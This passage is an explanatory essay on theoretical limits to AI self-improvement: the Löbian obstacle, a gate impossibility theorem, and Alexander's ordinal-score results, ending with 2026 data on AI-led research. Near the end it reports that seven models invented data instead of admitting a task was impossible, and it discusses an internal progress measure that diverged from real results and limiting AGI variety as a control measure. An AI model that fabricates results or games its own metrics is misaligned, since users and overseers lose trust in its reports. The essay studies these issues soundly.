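A closely related problem in AI safety is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. It concerns an agent that acts only when it can prove that an action is acceptable. Before it hands control to a successor that works the same way, the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem makes this difficult. If a theory proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ is true", it already proves φ. A theory that proved this implication for every φ would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

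The agent can still trust a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but the axioms then weaken with each generation, much as Alexander's scores fall. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated this as a problem and looked for ways an agent could approve a successor as strong as itself. Alexander instead assumes the strict standard of trust and works out what follows.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a different limit on approving successors. They define a gate as a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement for the current agent. They show that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, and they have formalized this theorem in Lean.

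In the simplest case, an agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current agent scores 0, and the proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate must either accept a replacement that is no better or reject one that is better. Randomness does not help if the gate must give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time in every case.

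Time limits help, because a gate can run each of a finite number of candidates for a fixed number of steps and compare the results exactly. But the timed score can then diverge from the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates, each of which makes the agent fast at one more task but unable to do another. With 20 tasks, ten updates raise the number it solves within the time limit from 0 to 10, but reduce the number it can solve without a limit from 20 to 10.

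The theorem does not rule out self-improvement. A gate that accepts an update only when there is a proof that it is an improvement never accepts a bad update, but it rejects infinitely many good ones. On an ordinary measure of performance, such a gate can still approve many better successors. For instance, it is easy to prove that a program that outputs 1 beats one that outputs 0. But Alexander's theorem implies that, on the ordinal score, a parent that approves only children whose code it knows and whose truthfulness it can prove from its own axioms will reject every child that scores at least as high as it does, including the stronger child described above.

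## Knowledge of the code, outside help and collaboration

The argument also assumes that an AGI that creates a child without help knows the child's code, which Alexander calls the key assumption. To support it, he cites a 1951 lecture by the logician Kurt Gödel, who said that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", since they have only the properties he gave them.

Gödel's remark supports Alexander's premise less than it seems to. Gödel argued that mathematics is not merely a human creation, because if it were, people would know everything about it. He considered the objection that engineers cannot fully predict the machines they build, and replied that engineers work with existing materials and do not create out of nothing. An AGI that builds a machine is in the same position as those engineers. But Alexander's premise also requires much less than Gödel's remark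 claims. The parent needs to have the child's program, not to predict everything the child will do, and anyone who writes a program alone normally has its text.

Developers train modern AI models instead of writing them line by line. A training program adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model does well on its training data, and even experts can't tell from the weights what the model will do. This does not by itself break the premise. If an AGI trains a child with a program and data it knows, it can write another program that repeats the training, simulates the result and lists what the child knows. The theorem requires only such a program, so the parent never has to look at the weights. Neither of Alexander's papers discusses trained models, but this follows from his definitions. The parent lacks such a program only if something it does not know went into making the child.

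### Cost, chance and later learning

The parent never has to run the child's code, so it does not matter if simulating the child would take too much computation. Alexander compares this to programming in languages such as Haskell, where people routinely combine and transform functions without running them.

A parent might also leave part of the design to chance, for instance by tossing a coin 20 times while writing the child and not looking at the results. It would then know only that the child is one of about a million possible machines. Alexander extends the theorem to this case. If any of these machines were not truthful, the parent could not rule out that this machine was its child. So a parent that knows its child is truthful must know that all of these machines are truthful. Since it also knows all their codes, it scores higher than all of them, including its actual child.

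This reasoning assumes that the parent's trust is based only on what it knows about the list. A reliable examiner could tell the parent that its child was truthful without saying which machine the child was. The parent would then know this about its child but not about the other machines, and Alexander's proof would fail. But the examiner would count as outside help.

Alexander considers only finite lists, but the argument also works for an infinite list if a program can generate it and the parent knows that every machine on it is truthful. The parent can write a program that prints every notation any of the machines knows. The parent knows that this program is itself a notation, so it scores higher than every machine on the list.

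Another objection is that the parent knows the child's code only at the moment of creation, and the child may learn more afterwards. Alexander replies that the child has made only finitely many observations at any given time, so we could tell the parent all of them before comparing the two machines.

This reply compares the child with an updated parent rather than with the parent that made it. Suppose a parent scores ω·3 and its child scores ω·2. A mathematician then teaches the child that a certain program for ω² is a notation, which raises the child's score above ω². If we tell the parent this too, and it still knows that the child is truthful, the theorem implies that the parent again scores higher than the child. But the child still scores higher than the parent did when it made the child. That is enough for an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require machines to surpass earlier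 machines that have since learned everything their descendants learned.

A child can never overtake its original parent by learning if the parent knows from the start that the child will stay truthful whatever it observes. A program can generate every finite series of observations the child might make, so the argument about endless lists applies, and the child always scores below the parent. The parent has no such guarantee about a child that believes its teachers, since Alexander notes that an agent can pick up false claims about notations by trusting an unreliable agent.

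### Two parents with secrets

When two AGIs each write a secret part of a child AGI, neither knows the whole code, so the theorem does not apply. Alexander argues that if the two trust each other, both should still be able to trust the child.

Alexander says only that a child AGI created by collaborating parents might score higher than they do. He gives no example, but his definitions make one easy to construct. Suppose one parent knows that if a statement A is true, then program n is a notation, and the other parent knows that A is true. If each writes what it knows into the child, the child can deduce that n is a notation, which neither parent knows.

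For instance, let m be a program for the large ordinal ε₀, and let A be the statement that m is a notation. Let n be the usual Print loop started from m, so that n names ε₀+ω. The first parent understands loops but knows no notation for ε₀ or any larger ordinal. The second parent knows that m is a notation but does not know what any other program prints.

| Machine | What it knows | Score |
|---|---|---|
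| First parent | If m is a notation, n is a notation | At most ε₀ |
| Second parent | m is a notation | ε₀+1 |
| Child | Both facts, and therefore that n is a notation | At least ε₀+ω+1 |

Kreisel's theorem suggests that pooling a fact purely about whole numbers would not raise the score in this way.

The child's advantage comes entirely from pooling what its parents know. If the second parent had simply told the first that m is a notation, the first would have known that n is a notation too, without creating a child. If the parents show each other their parts of the code afterwards, each will know the child's whole code and that the child is truthful, so each will score higher than the child. Secrecy affects the parents' scores but not the child's.

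A finite group of truthful AGIs therefore cannot raise its scores forever by collaboration alone. Suppose the members and their descendants write into their children only what they know, and learn nothing from outside. Everything a descendant knows then follows from the founders' combined knowledge, so no descendant can exceed the fixed score of that knowledge. To go higher, the group needs new information, or members willing to give their children axioms that the parents do not know to be true.

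Trust between the parents also limits what they can know, which neither paper discusses. Two AGIs cannot both know each other's code and truthfulness, because each would then have to score higher than the other. If an AGI knows that its partner is truthful, and that its partner knows the AGI is truthful, it can deduce its own truthfulness, so by Reinhardt's result it cannot know its own code.

Alexander gives a separate limit for parents with a common ancestor. If one AGI created both parents by itself, and can infer the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, it must score higher than the child. In the example above, an ancestor that knew what it had written into each parent would already know that n is a notation. The limit does not apply if the parents have since learned something the ancestor does not know. Alexander suggests there may be a similar law about grandparents, and leaves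 open how the first AGIs that humans create would limit the intelligence of later generations.

### The law for AGIs and the law for plants

Alexander's Knight–Darwin law for AGIs applies the result on endless chains to AGIs that create other AGIs. If a lone creator always knows its creation's code, then in any endless line where each AGI creates the next and knows that the next is truthful, some AGIs must have more than one creator. These collaborations must keep happening, though perhaps only at long intervals, because otherwise an endless line of lone creations would follow the last one. Darwin thought the same of crosses between organisms.

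Both laws rule out endless lines of descent through single parents, but for different reasons. Darwin's law is based on the observation that inbreeding harms plants and animals, though it goes well beyond what anyone has observed. Alexander's follows from his theorem and the fact that ordinals are well-founded. Inbred plants are often visibly smaller or less fertile, whereas an AGI with a lower score than its parent may outperform it at every practical task. Crossing tends to restore a plant's vigour, but collaboration between AGIs only removes one of the theorem's conditions, and the child may still score lower than both its parents.

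The analogy works better for related parents. In his 1876 book, Darwin reported that crossing two flowers on the same plant did little or no good, and concluded that the benefit of a cross depends on differences between the parents. Similarly, a second AGI can raise the child's score only if it knows something the first does not.

It is also hard to be sure that every member of a line had only one parent. Alexander mentions that a storm might damage a plant that normally keeps its pollen enclosed, causing it to release some. An AGI could get outside help even more easily, since one true sentence, such as "m is a notation", might be enough to raise its child's score.

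Alexander also offers what he calls non-rigorous speculation about AI research. He suggests that if AGIs must collaborate to keep reproducing, the ability to collaborate may be fundamental to being an AGI, and researchers might prioritize multi-agent systems. An AGI that believed it was the only entity in the universe would have trouble finding partners. He also imagines a kind of AGI genetics, in which the child of two AGIs with different operating systems shows traces of both.

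Alexander suggests that people who want robust AGIs might create many different kinds, so that the AGIs can produce more AGIs together, while people who worry about losing control might limit variety. In the extreme case, they might create only one AGI or isolate AGIs from one another completely.

Limiting variety would be a weak safeguard, because a lone AGI could still create children that it could not vouch for, and even children that score lower could be faster and more dangerous. The number of AGIs also matters less than what they know. A thousand copies with the same knowledge would gain nothing by pooling it, while a single AGI with an internet connection can keep getting outside information.

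### AI development in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, but not alone. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

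The estimate is rough. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic used its own models to assess how much its models contributed to about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimates of the overall pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. According to a summary by Globaia, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping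 human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

Published research shows a similar dependence on outside help. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all describe systems that improve under an automatic test while people check the outcomes. Improvement was strongest where the test was most reliable, as with a program that checks proofs, and weakest where a model relied only on its own judgment.

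One system in the survey, A-Evolve-Training, came much closer to working alone. It ran four rounds of further training on an existing 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs and selected what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. The system also detected that its internal measure of progress kept rising while its external results did not, and it changed its search in response. However, people had set the goal and the range of options, and the system needed the external results to detect that its own measure had become misleading.

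Several of Alexander's premises fail in this setting. The creator is not alone, because people choose goals and supply data, and tests provide new information. Today's models are also not truthful in his sense. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave seven leading models tasks that they could not complete honestly because data were missing. All seven invented data instead of reporting that the task was impossible. The premise that the creator knows its creation is truthful also fails when a model helps to train its successor. Developers rely on tests, which can reveal errors but cannot show that everything a model would ever assert is true.

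The assumption that the creator knows the code is closer to realistic. An AI agent with access to a finished model's files can write a program that loads and runs it, even if people supplied all the training data. A creator that had outside help during training may therefore still know the code. If such an agent also knew that the model was truthful, and both met Alexander's other idealizations, the theorem would apply and the agent would score higher than the model.

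AI agents also collaborate without the secrecy in Alexander's example. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, published in April 2026, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers and agents tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings with one another. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents made progress by running experiments whose results none of them knew in advance, which a machine in Alexander's empty room cannot do.

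Chen and colleagues cite another theoretical result, by Hector Zenil, that language models trained on their own output cannot improve without limit unless they keep receiving outside information or gain a way to build symbolic models. This result is closer to current practice than Alexander's theorem because it concerns how models learn and does not require a parent to know that its child is truthful. It would not stop AI companies' current progress, since people, new data and experiments keep giving their models outside information.
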